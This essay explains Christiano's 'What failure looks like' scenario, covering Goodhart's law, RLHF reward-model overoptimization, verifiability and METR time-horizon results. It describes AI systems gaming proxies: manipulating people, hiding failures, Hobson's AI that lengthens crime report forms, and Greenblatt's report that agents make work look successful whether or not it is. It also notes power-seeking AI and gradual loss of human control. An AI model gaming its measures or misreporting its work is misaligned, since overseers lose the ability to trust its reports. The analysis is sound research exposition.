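# How optimizing measurable goals could displace human intentions

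## The story and the claims it depends on

People who run large organizations usually pursue their goals through quantities they can measure. A police chief who wants less crime watches the number of crimes that citizens report. A charity that wants to improve lives counts the people who say their lives have improved. A quantity that stands in for a goal is called a proxy, and the intended goal is what the people who chose the proxy want. Proxies are useful because anyone can check them, and many work tolerably well as long as nobody optimizes them too hard. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, worry that machine learning will optimize proxies very hard, and across a whole society at once.

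People in the field usually discuss this worry in the form Paul Christiano gave it in *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, who worked at the AI company OpenAI, published the piece on the forum LessWrong and said in it that none of its concerns were new. Its first part, "You get what you measure", opens with an example about a voter.

Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or they can build a model that predicts his behavior and use it to search for actions that lead him to vote for Alice. Either method suits any goal whose success shows up quickly and clearly. Now suppose they want to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, which depends on whether electing her would help create the kind of society he wants. Christiano argues that trial and error won't achieve this, and that the helper has to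 understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Data still matter, but the helper needs that understanding even to know what to conclude from them.

Christiano gives five pairs of goals that split in the same way, the easy one first:

- persuading someone, against helping them find out what is true (Christiano credits the writer Wei Dai with making this one crisp)
- making someone feel less uncertain, against adding to what they know about the world
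- raising the life satisfaction that people report, against helping them live good lives
- lowering reported crime, against preventing crime
- increasing someone's wealth on paper, against increasing their real control over resources

A measure and the goal it stands for usually move together. Reported crime usually falls because crime has fallen, but it can fall for other reasons. Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, imagined an AI system that is given the task of cutting the crime rate and lowers reported crime by making the crime report form longer.

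Easy goals had this advantage long before computers. Christiano claims that machine learning widens the gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search enormous spaces of possible actions. Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, asked why AI should make such an old human failing worse. Christiano answered that "machine learning" mostly refers to technologies that either try many things and do more of what works, or consider many things and do the one that a model predicts will work. These are the two methods for winning Bob's vote. He granted that nothing about AI in general makes it better at easy goals than at hard ones, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong.

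### How training turns a score into behavior

Training a machine learning system means adjusting its parameters, a large set of numbers, to raise or lower a quantity called the objective. In reinforcement learning, the branch most relevant here, the objective is a reward that the system collects by acting. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds of trial and error, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The rule that links each temperature to an action is called its policy.

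A one-line reward comes close to capturing what a thermostat's owner wants, but nobody can write such a line for "a helpful answer". *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) assumes a human overseer instead of a reward supplied by the environment. The overseer looks at pairs of short stretches of behavior and picks the better one in each pair. The system tries to produce behavior the overseer would prefer while asking for as few comparisons as possible. Christiano had therefore helped develop the main technique for training AI on human approval before he wrote the 2019 story.

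That technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For language models, Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing the text. Next they collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts, as a single number, how well people would rate a piece of text. In the last step, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third.

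In symbols, the last step looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer and *r* is the reward model's score. E stands for the average over prompts and answers. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from π_ref, the version it started as, and β sets the price of moving. A small β gives the optimizer more freedom to chase the score. In other words it allows more optimization pressure, which is how hard a system searches for actions that raise its score.

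The penalty is there because the score is a proxy. Lambert writes that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model at best correlates with how useful the final model will be. When training pushes too hard on the score, usefulness rises for a while and then falls, even as the score keeps climbing. This is overoptimization, or pushing a proxy past the point where further gains in it reduce the intended goal. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare fragments of text that a model repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. In such cases, the model has become better at earning a score that doesn't fully capture the intended goal.

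Economists knew the pattern decades earlier as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the idea about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it roughly this wording in 1997. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that in the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart said so at a conference in Sydney. He describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, and says he never expected people to take it so seriously.

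Strathern's version appeared in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Michael McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge academic, notes that she was following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. Later writers have sorted Goodhart effects into several types, but Goodhart already describes two things that go wrong once a target exists. The people being controlled change their behavior to meet the target, and the authority that set it may ignore any gaming it sees because it wants to report success.

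### What the proxies turn into

Christiano expects people to build proxies for what they care about and use the new optimizing power of machines to pursue those proxies. He gives four institutions as examples. In each, the proxy serves people at first but later diverges from what they wanted.

Corporations deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit. Eventually, pursuing profit mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing the regulators meant to supervise corporations, extorting and stealing. Investors own shares in these increasingly profitable corporations and sometimes try to use the money to change something in the world, but their advisers end up manipulating them into thinking that they have changed it.

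Law enforcement reduces complaints and increases people's reported sense of security. Eventually, it does so by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, coercing and manipulating citizens, and giving them a false sense of security. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems and help constituents. Eventually, politics damages people's ability to perceive problems and exposes them to increasingly convincing stories about where the world is going and what matters.

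Three of these four proxies are beliefs or reports of beliefs: the investor's sense of having made a difference, the citizen's feeling of safety, and the constituent's impression of a law. If optimization raises one of these proxies without serving the goal, it also distorts the information people would need to notice the failure.

Christiano gets from four failing institutions to a failing society by comparing human reasoning with new forms of reasoning sharpened by trial and error. He writes that people who think and talk about the future they want are currently a force powerful enough to steer society. He expects human reasoning to keep weakening relative to the new forms, even if it does not get worse in absolute terms, until optimization for easily measured goals decides where society goes instead of human intentions.

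In this story, people fight back and succeed for a while. They recognize a failing proxy, improve it, and add ad hoc rules against the manipulation they have spotted. But as the whole system grows more complex, repairing it becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people have to rely on trial and error for the repairs too. They then optimize the repairs for another easily measured objective, perhaps over a longer timescale. Eventually, millions of optimizers, each pursuing a simple goal, together resist any large attempt at reform.

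Christiano also doesn't expect a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public vaguely senses that they have, and populist movements push for poorly targeted reforms. Some states may actually slow down, but they soon fall behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites honestly disagree, because people really are getting richer for a while and the forces at work resemble familiar ones, such as corporate lobbying. The system is also optimizing for looking prosperous, among other things. Christiano calls this ending "going out with a whimper". Human control over the levers of power gradually weakens until people have no real ability to influence where their society is heading.

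### What the story takes for granted

Throughout, Christiano describes what he thinks would matter most if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their principal (the person or organization they act for) wants. In the comments, he said his median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

In the failures he had in mind, people work on safety and partly succeed. Their systems don't go around killing people, because even a crude objective, such as acting in ways that people would rate as acceptable on video, could probably prevent that. The videos still look fine after things have gone badly wrong, because the facts that would reveal the problem are too complicated for humans to understand.

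The story also depends on AI being used across much of the economy while there is still time for a gradual drift. Christiano noted that faster AI progress makes this less likely, and that with very fast progress, much the same problems would occur inside a single AI laboratory. In later replies, he added that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker.

Part II of the post is about AI systems that seek influence for their own ends, score well in training because good scores bring influence, and may later cause a sudden breakdown. In Part I, AI systems pursue the measures that people gave them, and the harm comes from what those measures leave out, so the story doesn't depend on AI systems that seek influence.

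### The argument in six claims

1. Goals that are easy to measure are easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, and machine learning widens the gap.
2. Under optimization pressure, proxies separate from the goals they stand for.
3. Many such proxies, optimized at once, come to steer society as a whole.
4. People's repairs to the proxies fall behind the failures.
5. The drift is gradual, and there is no point at which people clearly recognize it.
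6. In the end people lose control of their society's direction for good.

A reader can accept some of these claims without the rest. Claim 1 is comparative, so it would still hold if AI made people much better at pursuing hard-to-measure goals, as long as AI helped more with easy-to-measure ones. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post, reads Christiano this way and calls the result a form of "differential progress". Claim 2 concerns any single proxy, and it can be true of a company or a police force without much consequence for anyone else. Claim 3 has to extend the argument to a whole society, which requires the separate distortions to add up rather than cancel out.

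Claim 4 depends on how quickly failures occur compared with how quickly they can be repaired. The argument could still hold if claim 5 were false, because a society might see what was happening and still be unable to stop it. If claim 6 were false, though, people might recover after a long bad period. Christiano originally asserted that the loss would be permanent more than he explained why. He later named power-seeking by misaligned AI as the main way the problem would become permanent.

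## Why training favours goals that can be scored quickly

A model needs many attempts to learn from scores because each score provides little information. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and less when the result is predictable. If a model fails 99 times in 100, the average attempt yields about 0.08 bits. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts to get one success to learn from.

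Luck makes this worse, because a poor answer sometimes passes and a good one sometimes fails. Developers average over many attempts to reduce this random error, but halving it takes four times as many attempts. The extra attempts hardly matter when a program does the scoring. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an investor's guide, credits much of AI's recent progress to training on math and code, where developers can check millions of answers cheaply.

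Many of the things people want in the long run are hard to score quickly. The results may arrive late, depend mostly on other factors, or need an expert to judge them, and checking them is sometimes dangerous.

### Delay, noise and cost

A round of improvement consists of trying something, scoring it and adjusting. Daily feedback allows about 3,650 rounds in a decade, compared with one if the feedback takes ten years to arrive.

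Trying thousands of approaches at once makes up for surprisingly little of the disadvantage of waiting ten years for a score. Suppose that the quality of the approaches follows a bell curve and that the scores are exact. The best of 3,650 approaches will be about 3.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread) better than the average one. Someone with daily feedback can try two variants a day, keep the better one and start from there the next morning. That gains about 0.56 standard deviations a day, provided new variants keep spreading as widely around the latest winner, and it overtakes the ten-year experiment within a week. In practice the gains would shrink over time, but only the person with daily feedback could build on each result during those ten years.

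Long-term outcomes are also noisier than immediate ones. A company with an app that gives advice could judge a new version by the ratings users give right after a conversation or by how their lives are going ten years later. The advice affects the ratings fairly directly, but after ten years, health, work, family and luck will have obscured most of its effect.

The usual rule for comparing two groups is that each needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. If the new version raises ratings by 0.1 standard deviations, the company needs about 1,600 people per group. If it improves lives by 0.02 standard deviations, the company needs about 40,000. So the company can test the effect on ratings this week with 3,200 users,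 but to test the effect on lives it would have to follow 80,000 people for a decade, and it would probably have replaced that version of the app years before the test ended.

Cost also limits the number of scores. A million automatic checks at one cent each would cost $10,000, while a million checks that each took an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $100 million. This is one reason developers train reward models to stand in for human raters.

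When an outcome takes years to measure, a sensible person will look for an earlier sign, or proxy, that usually goes along with it. A school might use this term's test scores as a proxy for how pupils will do as adults. This makes frequent rounds of improvement possible, but each round improves the proxy. People can therefore end up optimizing a proxy even when they know what they want.

People do pursue slow goals with some success. Parents raise children by relying on explanations, other people's experience and some idea of why a thing should help, rather than by testing methods over thousands of childhoods and keeping the ones that worked. Christiano thinks hard-to-measure goals need this kind of understanding.

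### Easy to verify, slow to verify, unsafe to verify

Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, turned the link between checking and training into a general claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He starts from the fact that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent a diet in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

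The "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei names five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes a few seconds
- a checker can handle many solutions at once
- the check tracks the real quality of a solution as closely as possible
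- the check can rank solutions by how good they are

Wei uses "proportional" loosely, since he offers no scale for verifiability. His evidence is that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular. Benchmark results therefore show that AI does well where checking is easy, and they can't show much about how it does elsewhere. The better argument for the law is that quick, clean scores allow many training steps, and the model learns more from each step.

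Wei's favorite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and keeps improving on the good ones. One problem it has worked on is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. This problem has all five properties, and Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

Wei's list leaves out the danger of getting feedback. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin, who works on alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between feedback that is direct and feedback that is safe. Testing a drug in a petri dish harms nobody, but the result may not carry over to patients. Giving the drug to everyone would show whether it works, but it would be too late to protect the patients if it fails.

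For some goals the trade-off is manageable. A developer who wants an AI system that makes money can train it first on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, and finally by letting it raise a company's valuation by any legal means. Each stage is more direct and riskier than the last, but even a reckless company could probably learn from several failures. Griffin sees no such path for aligning a superhuman AI system, because nobody can release a misaligned one, watch the catastrophe and then correct the training. A safer signal is whether alignment research looks good to human evaluators, but Griffin doubts that optimizing for it would be wise.

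How serious this is depends partly on how well lessons from today's models apply to much stronger ones. One reader who replied to Griffin was fairly hopeful, because AI progress has so far been rapid but continuous.

Griffin also observes that some tasks are vague in themselves but serve a goal that is easy to measure. A document about a company's culture and a research idea are both hard to judge directly, but a good document might eventually increase profits, and the idea may later improve benchmark scores. The measurable goal can then provide a training signal for the vague work, though a sparse one. This matters for Christiano's story because it would help a corporation pursuing profit but not someone trying to help Bob think through his vote.

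### How large the gap is now

The best-known measure of progress on checkable work is the 50% time horizon, which researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. By May 2026, METR was warning there that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with much longer tasks that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The length of task that leading models can complete had been doubling every four months, and some capabilities are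 still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

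These numbers come from work that suits AI. METR explains that the tasks in its earlier set are self-contained and well specified, and that a program can score them. Most jobs aren't like that. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Software shows the difference well because people can both test code automatically and read it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief summary of METR's work, reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. They objected to the code's quality and to breaches of project conventions. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes on whether a maintainer would accept them.

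AI companies see something similar in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas were worth pursuing. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

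To estimate the difference, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used a composite index of benchmarks to estimate the time horizon METR's method would give each model, then compared the results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the benchmark-based horizons are themselves estimates and some of the tasks that employees give an agent may be impossible, an objection that Naam addresses. Even so, the gap would still be large if the true factor were well below 33.

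METR has also tested models on hard-to-check tasks, which neither a program nor a quick look by an expert can grade reliably. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The same article states that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with that rating. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

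Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. There is good evidence of a large gap between models' performance on these tasks and on tasks whose results can be verified. But models have also improved at open-ended work such as designing evaluations, so if the gap is growing, it is because they are improving faster on verifiable tasks.

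### Objections to the premise

Both methods Christiano described depend on a quick measure of success. Today's language models start with a different task. Before the training steps that Lambert describes, developers train a model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of human writing. Feedback is fast because it arrives at every word, but to predict what people write about friendship or justice, the model has to learn a lot about those concepts, without anyone having to score friendship or justice. When a user later asks for help thinking through a vote, the model can to some extent distinguish that from campaigning for Alice.

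This differs substantially from Christiano's picture, and it probably explains much of what current models can do on hard-to-check tasks. The asymmetry remains, though, because learning from text gives a model a starting point for both measurable and hard-to-measure goals, and later training on scores strengthens the measurable ones much more. A model may be able to recognise honest advice and still give something else if the scores reward it. It is unclear how much skill carries over from checkable tasks to the rest, but METR's results on designing evaluations suggest that some of it may.

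Developers can also make more goals scorable by writing a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain, and having another model check each item. This can give them fast and cheap scores for essays, medical advice or research plans. Wei recommends something similar, which is to prepare an answer key or a good set of tests in advance, because this makes a task much easier to check.

Averaging removes only random errors. If a grader gives slightly too much credit for confident prose, averaging more scores won't remove that error, and training will teach the model to write confidently. Graders therefore score hard goals by creating more proxies, whose value depends on how accurate they stay when models are trained to maximize them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has reported that current agents tend to make their work look successful whether or not it is, which is some reason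 for concern, though researchers are also developing better ways to supervise hard-to-score tasks.

A commenter on Christiano's post objected more broadly that Christiano seems to assume human reasoning will stay about as powerful as it is now, although people could use more capable AI to improve it. That would help with the understanding that Christiano thinks hard goals require. A voter with a good assistant could check more claims, and a legislator could hear the best case against a bill before voting.

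The objection is serious, but Christiano's claim can hold even if human reasoning improves, as long as optimization for measurable goals improves faster. People also tend to choose an assistant by how helpful it seems, which is quick to score, so companies may end up optimizing these reasoning aids to seem helpful. A good reasoning assistant also has to tell strong arguments from weak ones, which makes METR's result on philosophical arguments a little discouraging.

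### Whether the gap is widening

Whether the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing depends on how one measures it. In hours of human work, it almost certainly is, because when two quantities double at the same pace, the difference between them doubles too, even though their ratio stays the same. The lag in time may be a more informative measure. Naam's figure for OpenAI is a factor of 33, or about five doublings. At four months per doubling, the agents' performance on OpenAI's own research would be about 20 months behind their performance on benchmarks.

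That lag would stay constant if both kept improving at the same rate. METR found similar exponential trends across several domains, at very different levels, which is consistent with a constant lag. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from the benchmark trend. But four months is short, and employees may hand over harder tasks as their agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

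The border between the two kinds of work is also moving. A year ago models could not design an evaluation that METR's researchers would accept, and now some come close. FrontierCode turns a maintainer's judgment into a score that developers can try to raise. As this continues, the gap will probably shift toward tasks that are hard to score for more fundamental reasons: nobody can test them safely, people disagree about what a good result is, or the result takes ten years to appear, a delay that better graders do little to shorten. Progress on such tasks may also remain unclear, since researchers need reliable scores to plot a trend just as developers need them for training. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

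## How optimization separates a measure from its goal

Whether raising a measure also advances the goal depends on why the two moved together before anyone optimized the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways optimization can break this link. In their basic model, someone who can't observe the goal directly chooses among options by a measure, for instance by accepting only those that score above a threshold.

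### Four mechanisms

Suppose a police chief promotes the precinct commander whose district had the largest fall in reported crime. Part of the fall comes from skill and part from luck, such as a cold winter or a gang that moved away. The winner probably has more skill than the average commander but also more luck, and the luck won't carry over to the new job. This is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score on an imperfect measure also selects for errors that raise the score. The person chosen therefore turns out worse than the score suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, because every inexact measure has some error.

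In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A video service whose subscribers all watch between two and ten hours a week might find that those who watch more are more satisfied. If the company then optimizes for viewing time, some subscribers may end up watching forty hours a week because they can't stop, and the old data are a poor guide to their satisfaction. The company may have fitted a straight line to a relationship that curves at higher viewing times. Or very heavy viewing may have different causes from light viewing, in which case even a formula that fit the old range perfectly would fail.

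The longer crime report form that Hobson imagined is an example of causal Goodhart. Crimes lead to reports, and reports lead to the official count. A department that makes reporting harder acts on the middle of this chain, so the count falls while crime stays the same, and the count becomes a worse guide to crime. The department may have understood the old relationship well, but its own action changed it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a builder who relies on a model of wind speeds and puts up so many windmills that they slow the wind.

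Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. A legislator who counts letters from constituents to find out what they want gives lobbying firms a reason to write such letters. The legislator then mistakes the firms' letters for public opinion and votes the way their clients want. Sometimes the person who chose the measure creates the opponent by paying for results. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them.

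The other three mechanisms need only an imperfect measure and someone who optimizes it. The same act can belong to different types depending on who does it. Lengthening the form is causal Goodhart if a police chief does it in the hope of reducing crime, but adversarial Goodhart if a precinct commander does it to impress the chief.

### When the error is ordinary noise

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let the measure be M = V + E, where V is the goal and E is the error. Suppose V and E are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of the goal at a given score *m* is then

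E[V | M = *m*] = *m* · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here both variances are 1, so on average half of any score is V and half is error. A candidate with M = 4 has an expected V of 2.

Now suppose someone picks the highest scorer of 1,000 candidates. The largest of 1,000 standard normal values is about 3.24 on average. M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winner's score is about 4.6 on average, and the expected V is half that, about 2.3. That is far above the average of 0 and not very far below the 3.24 expected if someone could see V and select on it directly. Searching through a million candidates would raise the winner's score to about 6.9 and the expected V to about 3.4.

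Even a poor measure helps in this model. If the error has nine times the variance of the goal, the candidate with the highest measured score out of 1,000 has an expected V of about 1.

The overstatement is also easy to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate on evidence. In the first example, this means halving every score. If the measure is equally accurate for all candidates, the correction doesn't change which one to pick.

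### When the error has a heavier tail

All this depends on how the error is distributed. A distribution's tail describes how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare extremely quickly in a normal distribution, but much more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as that of personal wealth. When a distribution is heavy-tailed, a very large total usually comes from one enormous component.

The table shows the effect of giving E a heavy tail while keeping V, and the mean and standard deviation of E, the same as before. The error has density 2/(π(1 + *e*²)²), a rescaled version of the *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom.

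| Score M | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

At moderate scores the two errors are about equally harmless. With the heavy-tailed error, however, the expected V peaks at a score of around 3 and then declines toward 0, the average of all candidates. About one candidate in a trillion scores 10 or more with normal error, compared with about one in 4,500 with the heavy-tailed error, where such a score is almost always due to a huge error.

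Searching more candidates can therefore produce a worse result. Going from the best of 100 candidates to the best of 1,000 lowers the expected V from about 1.3 to 0.7 with the heavy-tailed error, but raises it from about 1.8 to 2.3 with normal error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved results of this kind for several families of distributions. When the error is normal, the correlation between the measure and the goal among top candidates fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law (a common kind of heavy tail), the correlation turns negative. They also derived a rough rule for how strict selection can safely be with power-law errors. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, which is high by the standards of social science, the strictest safe selection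 is the top 49%. Safely taking the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme merit, and the measure becomes a better guide to the goal as optimization increases. This may be the case in fields where a few successes are worth more than everything else combined. It might apply, for example, to an investor who picks the start-ups that score highest on a noisy measure.

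### When optimization does actual harm

In the table, the heavy-tailed error wastes the effort of selection, but the result is never worse than a random choice would give. This holds for any error that is independent of the goal, as long as selection is by a threshold. A better candidate is at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one, so those who clear it are on average at least as good as the whole group. Selection can leave people worse off than chance only if the error depends on the goal.

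A correlation between V and E isn't enough on its own to separate the measure from the goal. If the two are jointly normal, each extra point of M changes the expected V by the same amount at any score, so a measure that tracked the goal at first will continue to do so.

The result can be arbitrarily bad with other distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so ordinary statistics would not reveal a problem. The error differs only in its tail, which is heavier at lower levels of the goal. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Similarly, if the worst-run police departments had the most freedom to falsify their figures, a ministry that rewarded only spectacular improvements could end up mostly rewarding those departments.

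Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied another case, in which large errors tend to come with low values of the goal. Pushing the measure up then drives the goal to its minimum. It does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what one might expect, so the heaviness of the tail alone doesn't determine how bad the outcome is. They use three terms for what can happen as optimization becomes more extreme:

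- In benign Goodhart, the measure gradually stops distinguishing better from worse among the top options, but the goal still rises to its maximum.
- In weak Goodhart, the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, however hard anyone optimizes.
- In strong Goodhart, the expected goal falls to its minimum.

The normal example above is benign, and the heavy-tailed column of the table is weak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang earlier used "strong" more broadly, for any case where the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among top candidates. They would call the heavy-tailed column strong, although selection there still does a little better than chance.

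A connection between error and goal can also arise because the optimizer changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommendation algorithm whose users' stated preferences drift toward whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose the algorithm's settings underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings, the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. But the setting with the highest measured score, about 61,000, scored only 986 on the goal, where the best setting would have scored about 56,500. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, and the numbers depend on assumptions they chose. The simulation does show how a test on fixed data can miss a failure that appears only after deployment.

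### Which kind of error AI training has

For AI models, the obvious safeguard is the KL penalty, which RLHF applies when a model moves away from the starting model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model behaves as before, except that one answer in 100,000 now earns a reward of a million through some error. This adds 10 to the average reward without making the answers any more useful. If the errors have the tail used in the table, the KL divergence is only about 0.0003, compared with about 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 answers each time.

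Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, meaning only that the model ends up no more useful than it was at the start. They proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and usefulness has no upper limit, loosening the penalty enough makes the model as useful as one likes.

Kwa and colleagues then examined the rewards that two open reward models gave to 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, and the search found nothing extreme enough to exploit in the way their theorem describes. This is reassuring about those two models, but both were small even by the standards of the time. Kwa and colleagues caution that errors are probably not independent of the goal in practice, and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

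Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or calculate in advance where further optimization starts to do harm. They add that the error can grow in any of the many respects the objective leaves out, and conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default. They therefore want to limit how hard developers optimize such systems.

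The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second is weaker. Not knowing the shape of the tail is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy, and Kwa and colleagues found mild evidence to the contrary. The theorems also cover only particular families of distributions. And developers don't have to predict the turning point if they can judge the results well enough to notice when they reach it.

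### Overoptimization in reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment on this question. Collecting enough human ratings to trace the whole curve would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated this "gold" model's score as the true goal and used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

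They optimized in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. Both produced the same general picture, in which the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. The formulas that fitted the gold score R best were

R = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*

R = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

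where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to each setup. Roughly, α describes how fast the true score improves at first and β how strongly overoptimization drags it down. In the best-of-*n* formula the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held up when they later ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000.

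Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so optimization against them could go further before the gold score fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one and overoptimized by about the same amount. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL distance. Its effect was similar to stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

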